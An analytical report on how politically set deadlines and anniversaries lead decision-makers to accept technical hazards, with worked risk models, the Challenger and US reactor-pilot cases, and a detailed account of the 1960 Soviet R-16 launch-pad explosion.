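# Political deadlines and anniversaries as drivers of accepted hazards

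## What a political deadline is and how its effect can be tested

A political deadline is a date for a technical event that someone has set for reasons of politics or prestige rather than engineering readiness. The event may be a rocket launch, a bomb test, the start-up of a reactor or the release of a new AI model. Governments set many such dates in the twentieth century. Soviet officials liked to have something to announce by 7 November, the anniversary of the October Revolution, and President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Some of these projects finished on time, while others ended in disaster, like the Soviet R-16 missile that exploded on its launch pad in October 1960. Historians and accident investigators have often blamed the date. They may be right, but this is hard to prove, because a project with a famous date usually has other reasons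 to hurry, and some of the people on it might have taken the same risks without the deadline.

### Kinds of date

Political deadlines differ most in what the decision-maker loses by missing them, which may be prestige, money, office or a bargaining position. A commemorative date is a deadline that officials have tied to an anniversary or holiday, such as 7 November or May Day in the Soviet Union. If a rocket meant for that date is not ready, the next such occasion is a year away. A diplomatic appointment involves another government, so a leader who wants a test result before a summit may get nothing from a success that comes a week late. Someone who has made a public pledge mostly stands to lose prestige, and keeps some freedom to reinterpret the pledge.

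In Soviet industry, the deadline was the end of the plan period. Managers had to report a plant as finished by 31 December for it to count towards that year's plan, and they faced the same date again the next year. A rate commitment is a promise to make a certain number of launches or releases in a given period. No single launch matters very much under such a commitment, but every delay leaves less time for the next one, so the pressure continues after a success. Market launches are only partly political, since a company that wants to get ahead of a competitor has money at stake as well as prestige. For AI developers, the relevant figure is often the release cadence, the interval between new models, which can work much like a rate commitment even where nobody has promised anything.

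Unlike a political deadline, a technical window is a period set by physics or hardware within which an event must happen. For example, a spacecraft can leave for Mars on a fuel-efficient path only for a few weeks roughly every 26 months, when Earth and Mars are in the right positions. No politician can extend those weeks, and engineers who miss them must wait about two years for the next window. Planetary missions are therefore a useful comparison, because a window may put people under as much time pressure as a head of state's deadline does.

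None of these dates has to cause harm if the plan has enough schedule slack, which is spare time that can absorb problems without moving the final date. Trouble becomes likely when the slack is used up and missing the date would still have serious consequences.

### Accepted and unrecognised hazards

People can accept a danger for the sake of a date only if they know of it, so an accepted hazard is one that the decision-makers knew of, at least in outline, and chose to proceed with. An unrecognised hazard is one they had not identified when they made that choice. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. In the glossary of its *System Safety Handbook*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2000) counts a risk as acceptable only after someone has identified it and put it to management for acceptance.

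The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how hard the line can be to draw in practice. The shuttle broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that NASA had been worried about these seals for some time. On one 1985 flight, the main O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and the backup ring had begun to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which required the problem to be resolved, or explained away with good reasons, before the next flight. He told the commission that he had waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

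That is an accepted hazard, recorded in the words of the man who accepted it. But the two management levels above Marshall apparently did not know about the constraint, although headquarters had heard a briefing on seal erosion in August 1985, which concluded that it was safe to fly. The joint that failed on Challenger was also a different type, a field joint, and Marshall had recorded no similar constraint for that type. Engineers at Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned in writing that the same thing could happen in a field joint. People still disagree about what those engineers could have known. Edward Tufte, who writes on statistical graphics, argued that they had the information they needed but failed to display it clearly; *Representation and Misrepresentation* disputes this.

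Haste can also leave a hazard undiscovered, as when a manager cancels a test to save a fortnight and never learns of the fault it would have found. Strictly speaking, that fault is an unrecognised hazard, but the manager accepted a gap in the team's knowledge. Such cases count as accepted hazards in this report if the people in charge understood what the test was for.

### Four questions to put to each case

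Four questions help to separate a date that changed a decision from one that merely stood nearby on the calendar:

- Was there a date, and do documents from the time record it, or only memoirs?
- Who knew of the hazard?
- Which test, margin or rule did people drop to keep the date?
- Would they have made the same choice without it?

A recent American case is useful for practising the test, partly because it does not begin with an accident. In an executive order of 23 May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), President Trump told the energy secretary to approve at least three experimental reactors in a new pilot programme, with the goal of each reaching criticality (a chain reaction that keeps going without an outside source of neutrons) by 4 July 2026. The order does not mention the anniversary of American independence.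 The energy secretary, Chris Wright, made that connection later, when he described the request as three reactors "by the 250th anniversary of our great country", as POWER reported in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, a sympathetic article in the Breakthrough Journal, conceded that the choice of day was "certainly for effect" and matched no specific need.

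The work is rarely this easy for historians of the Soviet programmes. Secrecy pervaded the whole Soviet space effort and official histories were missing, according to *Cosmic Contradictions* (Siddiqi, 2011). Participants' memoirs and diaries filled the gap, as *Privatising Memory* (Siddiqi, 2004) describes, but these are personal reflections, many of them from decades after the event. Pictures from the time also need care. *Why Are We Telling Lies?* (Gerovitch) recounts how the cosmonaut Vladimir Shatalov, after climbing out of his capsule in January 1969, had to get back in and come out again because the cameraman had missed it. Launches can also easily fall near a holiday by coincidence. If any launch in the fortnight before one of three annual holidays counts as "timed for the holiday", a launch on a randomly chosen day has a more than one in nine chance of qualifying.

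It is harder to say who knew of the hazard in the reactor programme, because the parties disagree about whether there was one. Officials at the Department of Energy rewrote the safety rules for the new reactors over the autumn and winter and shared them with the companies. The public learned of this only in January 2026, from NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, told NPR that he was "absolutely worried" about the reactors. The department replied that it had removed unnecessary regulation without jeopardising safety, in which case nobody accepted a hazard. Lyman countered in NPR's *The Trump Administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) that the designs had existed mainly on paper, and that any reactor can have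 a severe accident, however safe it looks on paper. If he is right, some of the danger would be unrecognised.

The cuts themselves are much less in doubt. Officials removed more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total by NPR's count. They dropped ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), the principle that operators must keep radiation doses below the legal limit whenever they can. A former lawyer for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the usual regulator of commercial reactors, said that its removal could mean less concrete shielding and longer shifts for workers. The department also dropped the requirement that each critical safety system have a designated engineer, and raised the dose at which an official accident investigation begins. It separately exempted the reactors from environmental review.

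Much of the loosening would probably have happened without the Fourth of July deadline. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that officials rewrote the rules to help meet it. But in other sections of the order, which don't mention 4 July, the president also called for faster reactor approvals and for the department to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews. When Wright approved the end of ALARA in January 2026, his stated reasons included the economic burden on the industry. Some outsiders also thought parts of the change were reasonable. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, agreed that ALARA was worth reconsidering, and Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, called the environmental exemption appropriate for some of the reactors.

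The date better explains the pace. Huff said a research reactor usually takes two years or more to build from the start of construction, and the order left a little over thirteen months for both approval and construction. Four reactors met the deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026). One belonged to a sister programme, so the pilot programme's third reactor was the one that the company Aalo brought to criticality at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July.

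What the companies had to do by that day also matters. Three of the four reactor start-ups were at zero power, a physics test that leaves little radioactive material in the core compared with full operation. A project can meet its deadline by attempting less, and this is often the safer way to meet it. Some companies also did not treat the day as binding, and at least two could bear to miss it. *Red, white and glowing blue* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Radiant told reporters in June that it would probably miss the date. Oklo, another participant, announced criticality only in August, according to *US test reactors achieve milestones* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

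### Selection on the outcome

Most writing about deadlines and safety starts from a disaster and works back to the date. This invites selection on the outcome, the error of studying only deadlines that ended in disaster and inferring that deadlines cause disasters. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) explains why this misleads. Looking only at cases with the outcome shows what they have in common, but researchers also need to know whether cases without the outcome have it too.

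Geddes's example was the claim that repressing labour helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had based it on a handful of fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, all of which kept their unions weak. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries, it accounted for only 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. She added that such a simple test could not prove the theory false.

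The same point can be put in symbols. Let D stand for "had a political deadline" and A for "ended in an accident". What one wants to know is how much likelier an accident is with a deadline than without, and from the rules of probability

P(A|D) / P(A|not D) = [P(D|A) / P(not D|A)] × [P(not D) / P(D)]

Accident reports can supply P(D|A), the share of accidents that happened under a political deadline, but not P(D), the share of *all* projects that had one. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the reports show a deadline in eight accidents out of ten. If eight in ten of all projects had a deadline, the ratio of the accident rate with a deadline to the rate without one is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the deadlines made no difference. If only two in ten had one, the same reports give a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16.

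Selection can also hide a real effect, as in a well-known example from the Challenger inquiry. The commission printed two plots of O-ring damage against temperature, one with only the damaged flights and one with every flight. Among the damaged flights, temperature does not seem to matter much, because rings were damaged in warm weather as well as cold. Including the undamaged flights reveals the effect, since only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer showed damage, whereas every colder launch did, according to findings printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

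The remedy is to look at deadlines that passed without incident and at hazardous projects that had no deadline. The test also needs a clearly defined outcome. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) describes how arguments over selection bias stall because the two sides have different outcomes or comparison groups in mind. Here the outcome is the decision to accept a hazard. Accidents are a poor measure of that decision, since people often take a bad risk without having an accident, and some accidents come from dangers that nobody had seen.

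### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives are most reliable on whether a deadline existed and who had been told what. They seldom show what would have happened without the deadline, and an order given by telephone may leave no record. Memoirs can fill that gap, but memoirists know how events turned out and often have a reputation to protect.

An official inquiry can question the responsible manager while memories are fresh and see papers that historians might wait decades for. But governments usually order inquiries only after an accident, so the cases they cover are selected on the outcome. An inquiry's terms can also be narrow. The Rogers Commission did not interpret its mandate as requiring a review of the shuttle's budget or of every aspect of the programme, and the matters it left out may partly explain the crowded launch schedule.

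The cleanest way to learn whether a deadline itself changes behaviour is to run an experiment in which researchers randomly assign a deadline to some people and not to others. However, the stakes in these experiments are usually small, and the participants face no political pressure to deliver.

Statistical studies can include the hundreds of uneventful projects that never get an inquiry, which lets researchers estimate the missing P(D). However, they provide little evidence of what anyone knew at the time. Because political deadlines are not assigned at random, the projects that have them may also be newer or more urgent than the rest, and therefore more dangerous even without the deadline.

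## Why a fixed date can make decision-makers accept more risk

Testing makes most machines safer, but every extra week uses resources, so all projects have to stop at some point. A political deadline can make them stop sooner. The simplest explanation is that missing the date carries a penalty. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how slight that penalty can be and still have this effect.

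### A worked model

Suppose that a rocket has a 40 per cent chance of exploding if the team launches it today, and that every four weeks of testing halves the chance. After t weeks, the probability of an accident is

p(t) = p0 · exp(−kt)

where p0 = 0.4 and k = 0.173 per week, the rate that gives a halving every four weeks. An accident costs L = 1,000 units and each week of delay costs c = 2, so the expected cost of launching in week t is

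c·t + L·p(t)

Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces expected loss by more than 2 units. This holds until around week 20, when the hazard is about 1.2 per cent and k·L·p(t) = c. By then the team has spent 41 units on delay and still faces an expected accident loss of 11.5, for a total of about 52.5.

Suppose a politician has promised a launch in week 12. The hazard by then is 5 per cent, so launching means a loss of 24 units from delay and an expected loss of 50 from accidents, 74 in total. If missing the date carried no penalty, the team would wait. Let S be the one-time loss to the decision-maker from missing it. Waiting until week 20 then means a total loss of 52.5 + S, so launching in week 12 is better if S exceeds about 21.5 units. That is only about 2 per cent of the loss from an accident, yet it is enough to make a careful and well-informed person accept more than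 four times the hazard.

The result also depends on schedule slack. If early trouble uses up four weeks and leaves only eight for testing before the date, the hazard on the day is 10 per cent, and going ahead is justified only if S exceeds about 63.5 units. Someone who would lose 30 units by slipping would therefore keep the date after twelve weeks of testing but give it up after only eight.

So far the decision-maker has been assumed to bear the whole loss from an accident. In practice, much of it falls on the crew, the people living nearby or a successor in office. The table shows what happens when the decision-maker counts only part of L.

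| Share of L that the decision-maker bears | Week when testing stops without a date | Hazard at that point | Cost of slipping needed to keep a week-12 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.5 | 1.2% | 21.5 |
| Half | 16.5 | 2.3% | 4.5 |
| A quarter | 12.5 | 4.6% | almost nothing |
| A tenth | 7.2 | 11.5% | none: the launch has already happened |

A decision-maker who bears half the loss needs only a small extra incentive to keep the date. One who bears a quarter of the loss would launch in about week 12 even without the date. In that case, the decision-maker would accept a 5 per cent hazard because other people carry most of the risk, and a historian who noticed a national holiday close to the launch would be wrong to blame the holiday.

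The model is very simplified. It assumes that the team knows the hazard exactly, so it doesn't cover unrecognised hazards. It also assumes that a deadline has no effect on how fast people work and that one person makes the whole decision.

### When superiors can see the date but not the safety

In most large projects, the people who want the date don't do the work. A minister can easily see whether a rocket has flown by the anniversary, but not how thoroughly engineers checked its valves. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer rewards the easily measured part of a job and the rest is hard to measure.

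Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. He divides his effort between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and qualities such as attention to detail, which she can't. He is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, he can earn more by working on speed than on details, so he puts all his effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to the owner, so her best contract has no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

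They used this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buildings are more standardised, and their buyers can better specify and monitor quality. The authors mention another plausible reason, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel any such clause.

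The complete neglect of detail follows from the assumption that the builder cares only about his total effort and his pay. In a more general version of the model, the best reward for the measured task has the same sign as

B1 − B2 · C12/C22

Here B1 and B2 are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C12 is how much harder work on one task makes further work on the other, and C22 is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. When the two tasks compete for the same hours, C12 is positive, which weakens the case for rewarding punctuality. The case is stronger when work on one task helps the other, as with a test stand that saves time and also finds faults, because C12 is then negative.

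This explanation seems to fit a project manager whose career depends on the date. It is less convincing for engineers who know the crew, since they have strong reasons to care about safety without being paid for it. It also explains little when the head of a project understands the danger and orders the launch himself. However, it does suggest a remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. In a hazardous project, this would mean using inspectors with no stake in the date.

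### Attention to a target or to survival

Managers may not weigh probabilities the way these models require. March and Shapira, two organisation theorists, argued in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of how likely an outcome is, and that their decisions are affected more by whether their attention is on a critical performance target.

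In 1992 the same two authors turned this into a model. An organisation that is falling short may focus on either its target or its survival. While it focuses on the target, a larger shortfall makes it search harder for solutions and take more risks. Once it fears for its survival, it becomes rigid and cautious. Organisations usually focus on whichever of the two is closer, so risk-taking should rise as results get worse and then fall. Lehman, Hahn and colleagues extended the model to deadlines in *The Dynamics of the Performance–Risk Relationship Within a Performance Period* (2011). They argued that people mostly watch the target early in a period, and that those who are behind worry more about survival as the end approaches. The rise and fall in risk-taking should therefore be clearest just before a deadline.

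Researchers tested this on 22,603 decisions in American professional football. A team that has used three of its four attempts to advance the ball ten yards can kick it, which is usually the safer choice, or gamble on a fourth attempt. Teams gambled 6 per cent of the time in the first quarter of a game and 19 per cent in the last. The researchers' statistical model implied that, in the last quarter, a team about two touchdowns behind became 25 percentage points less likely to gamble after scoring a touchdown and the extra point, while a team about six touchdowns behind became 25 points more likely to gamble.

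The pattern fits the theory, but it may have a simpler explanation. A team six touchdowns behind has almost no chance of winning, so it gains very little by gambling and might play safe even if it doesn't fear for its survival. The decision-maker in the worked model also gives up the date when too much testing is missing, without any shift of attention. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested the shift of attention more directly, though an experiment is very different from a real launch decision. *Motivation and Ability* proposes instead that, as the shortfall grows, firms' motivation to take risks levels off for a while and then rises again.

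The theory is also hard to apply to politics, because survival could mean several things. A programme director may become cautious if he thinks a dead cosmonaut would end the programme. If he thinks a missed anniversary would end it, launching on time serves both survival and the target, so he has a strong reason to launch. Without separate evidence of what he feared, the theory can explain either decision after the event.

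### Missing a goal as a loss

A date can also matter when nobody will be punished for missing it. *Goals as reference points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999) argues that a goal changes how people value the results on either side of it. The paper draws on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. The reference point is often the present situation. *Savings subgoals and reference points* explains that when it is a goal instead, people experience falling short as a loss, even if they are better off than when they started. A rocket that is ready two weeks after the anniversary still works, but it may feel like a failure to the people who promised it for the day.

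Heath, Larrick and Wu argued that goals also bring diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further step away from the goal matters less than the one before. This makes gambling attractive. As an invented example, suppose a loss feels as large as its square root. A certain loss of 20 units from missing the date feels like 4.5. A 5 per cent chance of an accident that loses 1,000 units feels like only 1.6, although the average loss is 50. Someone who feels losses this way would rather risk the accident than accept the delay.

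That example probably overstates the effect. Prospect theory also holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, which would make them more careful about an unlikely disaster. Few people think of deaths the way they think of money. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, most managers preferred to take risks when returns were below target, but most of those shown potentially ruinous losses became cautious. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, questioned whether losses generally weigh more than gains and noted that people may use more than one reference point at once. An engineer could easily have both the anniversary and a safe landing in mind, and it is hard to predict which would matter more.

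### Drift without a date

All of these explanations concern a decision, or at least a moment when somebody could have said no. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, doubted that there usually was one. He pictured people at work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push towards the safety boundary, so the small changes people constantly try out add up to a drift in that direction.

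Backup protections can conceal the drift. If a plant has several defences against the same accident, someone can neglect one and see no ill effect. The danger this creates depends on whether other people, who may work in different departments or companies, have neglected the other defences. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's equipment, loading, passenger numbers and timetable, each trying to save money or time, and none of them could easily see in their daily work how these decisions combined.

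A political deadline would push people further in the same direction. But Rasmussen thought an accident would probably have happened anyway, because if one trigger had been removed, another would very likely have set it off later. People also knowingly accepted only part of the hazard, because each person knew about their own shortcut and perhaps nobody knew about all of them.

Rasmussen supported the theory with well-known disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Because he chose cases that ended in disaster, they cannot show how often organisations drift for years and then correct themselves. He accepted that safety campaigns can counter this drift, but only for as long as they continue. He had more hope for making the boundary visible, and thought that working close to a known limit might be safer than requiring a wide margin that people erode under pressure. A launch rule with a minimum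 temperature is such a boundary, because anyone who breaks it to meet a date has to do so knowingly.

### Deadlines as discipline

Deadlines also have advantages, some of which should make a project safer. Without a date, engineers can keep adding improvements. Each may be sensible on its own, but it adds parts that can fail and may invalidate tests done on the earlier version. When the date is fixed, adding a feature means leaving something else out. The team may end up with a simpler design, which in the worked model means a lower starting hazard, p0.

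A fixed date also forces people to settle arguments. If nobody has to choose between rival engines, two groups of engineers can keep developing them for years, and each engine gets only part of the available testing. Lehman and colleagues cite studies in which project groups reviewed their progress around the halfway point and changed how they worked. A group can identify the halfway point only if it knows when the project will end.

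Coordination may matter most in a programme with hundreds of suppliers. The maker of a fuel pump has little reason to hurry if it expects the guidance system to be a year late, and the guidance team may think the same about the pump. A common date lets each hire staff and book test stands with some confidence that the other parts will arrive on time. This works only if suppliers believe the date will hold, and they are more likely to believe it if moving the date would be embarrassing. That embarrassment also makes the date hard to move when a test goes badly.

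The worked model gives a rough estimate of how much discipline is needed. Suppose the week-12 date improves the team's work enough that the hazard halves every three weeks instead of every four. The hazard on the day is then 2.5 per cent, twice that of the slower team that waits until week 20, but the project is better off overall because its total expected cost is 49 units instead of 52.5. To bring the hazard down to 1.2 per cent by week 12, the team would have to halve it about every 2.3 weeks, or about 1.7 times as fast as the slower team.

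Teams without a date may also test for too long. If the engineers feel only a quarter of the cost of delay, they will keep testing until about week 28, and a deadline at week 20 would save the project money at little extra risk. The argument for a deadline is strongest when the date is set early and leaves enough slack. In the last weeks, the design is usually finished and the suppliers have delivered, so little except the tests is left to cut. Freezing the design early can also do harm if it prevents a change that would have made the machine safer.

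### Evidence that could contradict each theory

All these theories can be made to fit a disaster that happened near an anniversary, but their predictions for other cases differ more.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational trade-off | People cut tests when slipping is costly; after missing the date, they complete the tests | They cut just as much when slipping is cheap, or miss the date and launch days later with the tests still undone |
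| Rewarding the measured task | Teams cut work that their superiors cannot see, and independent inspection reduces the cuts | Teams cut closely inspected work just as readily |
| Shifting attention | Risk-taking is greatest when a project is moderately late, and falls when people fear for its survival | Risk-taking keeps rising however late the project is |
| Goals as reference points | People take more risks to meet a date even if missing it carries no penalty | Dates without penalties make no difference |
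| Drift | Safety margins shrink gradually, including in periods with no deadline | Margins hold steady for years, drop just before a date and recover afterwards |
| Discipline | Projects with dates have simpler designs and fewer late changes, and are no more hazardous than similar projects without them | Projects with dates keep all their features and cut the tests |

More than one of these theories may apply to the same project. An organisation might lose most of its safety margin by drift over several years, then give up the rest in a week to meet a date. To tell the two apart, a historian needs to know what the margin was before anyone set the date, and accident reports do not always go back that far.

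## The R-16 rocket explosion of October 1960

On 24 October 1960, two weeks before the anniversary of the October Revolution, a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan now known as Baikonur. Around a hundred people died, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Strategic Missile Forces and was in charge of the test. Nedelin had wanted to fly the missile before the holiday, and several later accounts blame that wish for the disaster. The anniversary may well explain why the missile was on the pad so early, but it explains much less of what people did there in the last two days.

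### The missile and the state commission

The R-16 was an intercontinental ballistic missile built to carry a nuclear warhead about 11,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union already had one such missile, Sergei Korolev's R-7, which had launched Sputnik but made a poor weapon. The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which could not be stored on board for long, so crews had to fill the tanks shortly before launch. KPI, Kyiv's polytechnic university, puts the preparation time for an improved R-7 at more than 20 hours.

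The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* explains that the R-16, which came from Mikhail Yangel's rival design bureau, could stand ready with full tanks for a few days. Its fuel, a form of hydrazine, and its oxidiser, nitric acid, ignite as soon as they mix. This makes the engine simple to start, but also easy to start by mistake. The tanks could not stay full for more than a few days because the acid eats away the seals in pumps and valves.

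A state commission ran the tests, as was usual for Soviet rockets. This was a temporary body of senior people from the institutions involved in a project. It reviewed test results, approved the launch crew and set the launch date. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev personally signed the list of members for the R-16. Nedelin was chairman, and his deputies included Yangel, the technical manager of the tests, and Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range. Boris Konoplev, the chief designer of the missile's control system, was also a member.

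The commission included the missile's designers and its military customer, which chaired it. Gerchik was supposed to enforce the safety rules, but Nedelin was his superior officer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that inspectors should instead have no stake in the launch date.

### The evidence for 7 November

RussianSpaceWeb reports that Nedelin and Yangel hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful launch for the anniversary of the October Revolution. The most specific evidence is in *Rockets and People*, the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), Chertok wrote that the project was ahead of schedule, with a first launch due in July 1961, when Nedelin decided to launch by 7 November 1960. If Chertok is right, Nedelin brought the test forward by about eight months.

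Chertok was well informed but not neutral, because he was a deputy to Korolev, whose bureau was competing with Yangel's. He also published his memoirs more than 30 years after the explosion, in Russian between 1994 and 1999, according to Siddiqi, who edited the English edition. Some evidence from the programme fits his account. Engineers had tested the propulsion units of both stages by August 1960, and the factory had as many as five missiles in production at the time of the accident, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile*. This evidence fits a project well ahead of schedule, but it fits equally well with one that had always planned to fly in the autumn.

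Accounts also differ on how eager Yangel was. *Nedelin Disaster* (Yoon, 2004) describes him as reluctantly agreeing to deliver the missile in September, while RussianSpaceWeb describes him as impatient to show Khrushchev what his team could do.

Plausible deadlines are easy to find near an accident, and Oberg (1990), in *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, described once choosing the wrong one. In 1981, when the Soviet government still kept the explosion secret, he mistakenly proposed that the rocket had been carrying a probe to Mars. The theory fitted the circumstances well. Two Mars launches had failed on 10 and 14 October, the launch window for Mars was closing, and Khrushchev had been at the United Nations that month, perhaps hoping for a feat to boast about. One clue that the rocket had nothing to do with Mars was that the ships used to track the Mars probes had set course for home before the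 explosion.

### From roll-out to explosion

Testing at the range began on 26 September, and veterans later agreed that the missile had problems from the start. On 3 October the commission set the launch for 23 October. Technicians struggled with the new control system but finished the indoor tests on 20 October and moved the missile to the pad the next morning.

The crew fuelled the R-16 on 23 October. Everyone not needed for the work was supposed to leave, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. The crew then found fuel leaking at more than 140 drops a minute. The technical managers called this acceptable as long as the leak was contained, and assigned a chemical unit to contain it. Both the crowd and the leak were accepted hazards, since the managers knew the rule and could see the leak.

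Next the crew had to fire small explosive charges to break the membranes, thin barriers that kept propellant in the tanks from entering the pipes to the engines. The mechanism was already known to be unreliable, according to *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a rocketry forum post by Lorenzo von Matterhorn that quotes Chertok at length. Yangel therefore had technicians climb in through a hatch and listen for the gurgle of flowing liquid. They wore no gas masks, because masks would have muffled the sound.

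Because of faults in the control panel, a command meant for the second stage's oxidiser line instead broke the membranes on the first stage's fuel line. Minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of one first-stage engine went off on their own, and a unit supplying the rocket with electrical power failed.

With the membranes broken, the missile could stand fuelled on the pad for no more than two days. There was no procedure for draining it, and a drained missile would have been unfit for another launch attempt. Gerchik later claimed that his team had proposed draining it anyway and been refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war. Chertok wrote that one man, Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, made the proposal, and that Nedelin replied, "The nation is waiting for us!" The official list of the injured includes a department chief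 at the range named S. D. Titov, so Gerchik and Chertok may be describing the same proposal.

The crew began replacing the valves and the power unit while the tanks were full. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the managers then stopped work for the night. In Lorenzo von Matterhorn's retelling, the crew worked through the night and had gone 72 hours without a break by the 24th. It is therefore uncertain how much exhaustion contributed to the next day's mistakes.

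By Chertok's account, General Andrei Sokolov, who headed a military research institute, suggested on the morning of 24 October that Nedelin move away from the missile. Nedelin called him a coward, and Sokolov left for Moscow. As the launch approached, the commission gathered at an observation post 800 metres from the pad. When the crew announced another half-hour delay, Nedelin had a driver take him back to the pad, where he sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. His subordinates followed him. Witnesses recalled at least two calls from the Kremlin that day, possibly from Khrushchev, asking when the R-16 would fly.

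The crew was now running several tests and launch preparations at once. One series of tests left the programming current distributor, a switch that turned on the missile's systems in a set order, in its post-launch position, which was wrong for a missile still on the pad. By the time people in the command bunker noticed, the batteries on both stages were live, according to one source because someone had worried about how they would work in the cold. The crew had also opened the second-stage membranes, so only one valve kept the propellants out of the engine.

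Someone then turned the distributor back to zero. As it turned, it triggered the valve through a backup command meant to start the second-stage engine in flight. The engine fired at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, and its flame burst through the first-stage fuel tank directly below. An estimated 250 people were around the missile. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with several colleagues. According to Chertok, two of them hoped to persuade him to delay the launch again.

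### How a technical window took over from the anniversary

Until the crew fuelled the missile, the launch set for 23 October could have slipped by two weeks and still beaten the holiday. Once the membranes broke, the crew could no longer use those two weeks, because the missile would not last beyond about 25 October. Their immediate deadline was now technical, and it would have been just as tight with no holiday approaching.

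The anniversary could still have influenced the refusal to drain the tanks. Draining meant giving up this missile, which had needed almost four weeks of work at the range before it reached the pad. A replacement could hardly have flown by 7 November. The second missile arrived only on 1 January 1961, though the accident caused some of that delay, since engineers had to improve the control system and Yangel was in hospital. Yoon writes that Nedelin refused because draining would have delayed the launch by at least several hours, which probably understates what he stood to lose. But losing the only missile ready to fly would have been a reason to refuse even without the anniversary.

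The holiday is a poor explanation for the risks of the final hours. Moving the spectators away would have taken very little time. Checking the distributor before connecting the batteries would probably not have taken long either, and the missile could still have flown within the two-day limit.

### The findings of the inquiry

A commission of inquiry sent by Khrushchev and led by Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, reached the pad the next morning. In its final report, the commission concluded that the direct cause was a design fault in the control system, which allowed the valve to operate out of sequence. No earlier test had revealed the fault. It said the crew could have avoided the fire by resetting the distributor before switching on the batteries. It also found that the managers had been too confident of the missile's safety and had therefore made decisions without thorough analysis.

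Neither the anniversary nor any other deadline appears in the findings that RussianSpaceWeb quotes or summarises. This is weak evidence that the date was unimportant, because the investigators had reasons to leave it out. They answered to Khrushchev, who was to receive the anniversary present and may have made the telephone calls. They also don't seem to have regarded haste as the problem, since they recommended repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days and resuming the tests in November. Brezhnev reportedly told the staff that no one would be punished because the guilty had already been punished.

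If the report is right about the control system, the fire started from an unrecognised hazard but was so deadly because of one that had been accepted. By comparison, nobody was hurt when a Titan I missile blew up in California a few weeks later, in December 1960, while a crew was lowering it into its silo. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* points out that the US Air Force limited who could be near fuelled rockets.

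### Why the death tolls differ

Estimates of the death toll range from 60 to 300, partly because people stopped counting at different times. The official list, signed on 27 and 28 October, gives 74 killed and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, and the bodies of two more soldiers were found outside the perimeter, bringing the total to 92 deaths. The Russian Emergencies Ministry's *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* (2024) ("The day when rockets do not launch at Baikonur") gives an official figure of 78 and cites Chertok's figure of 126.

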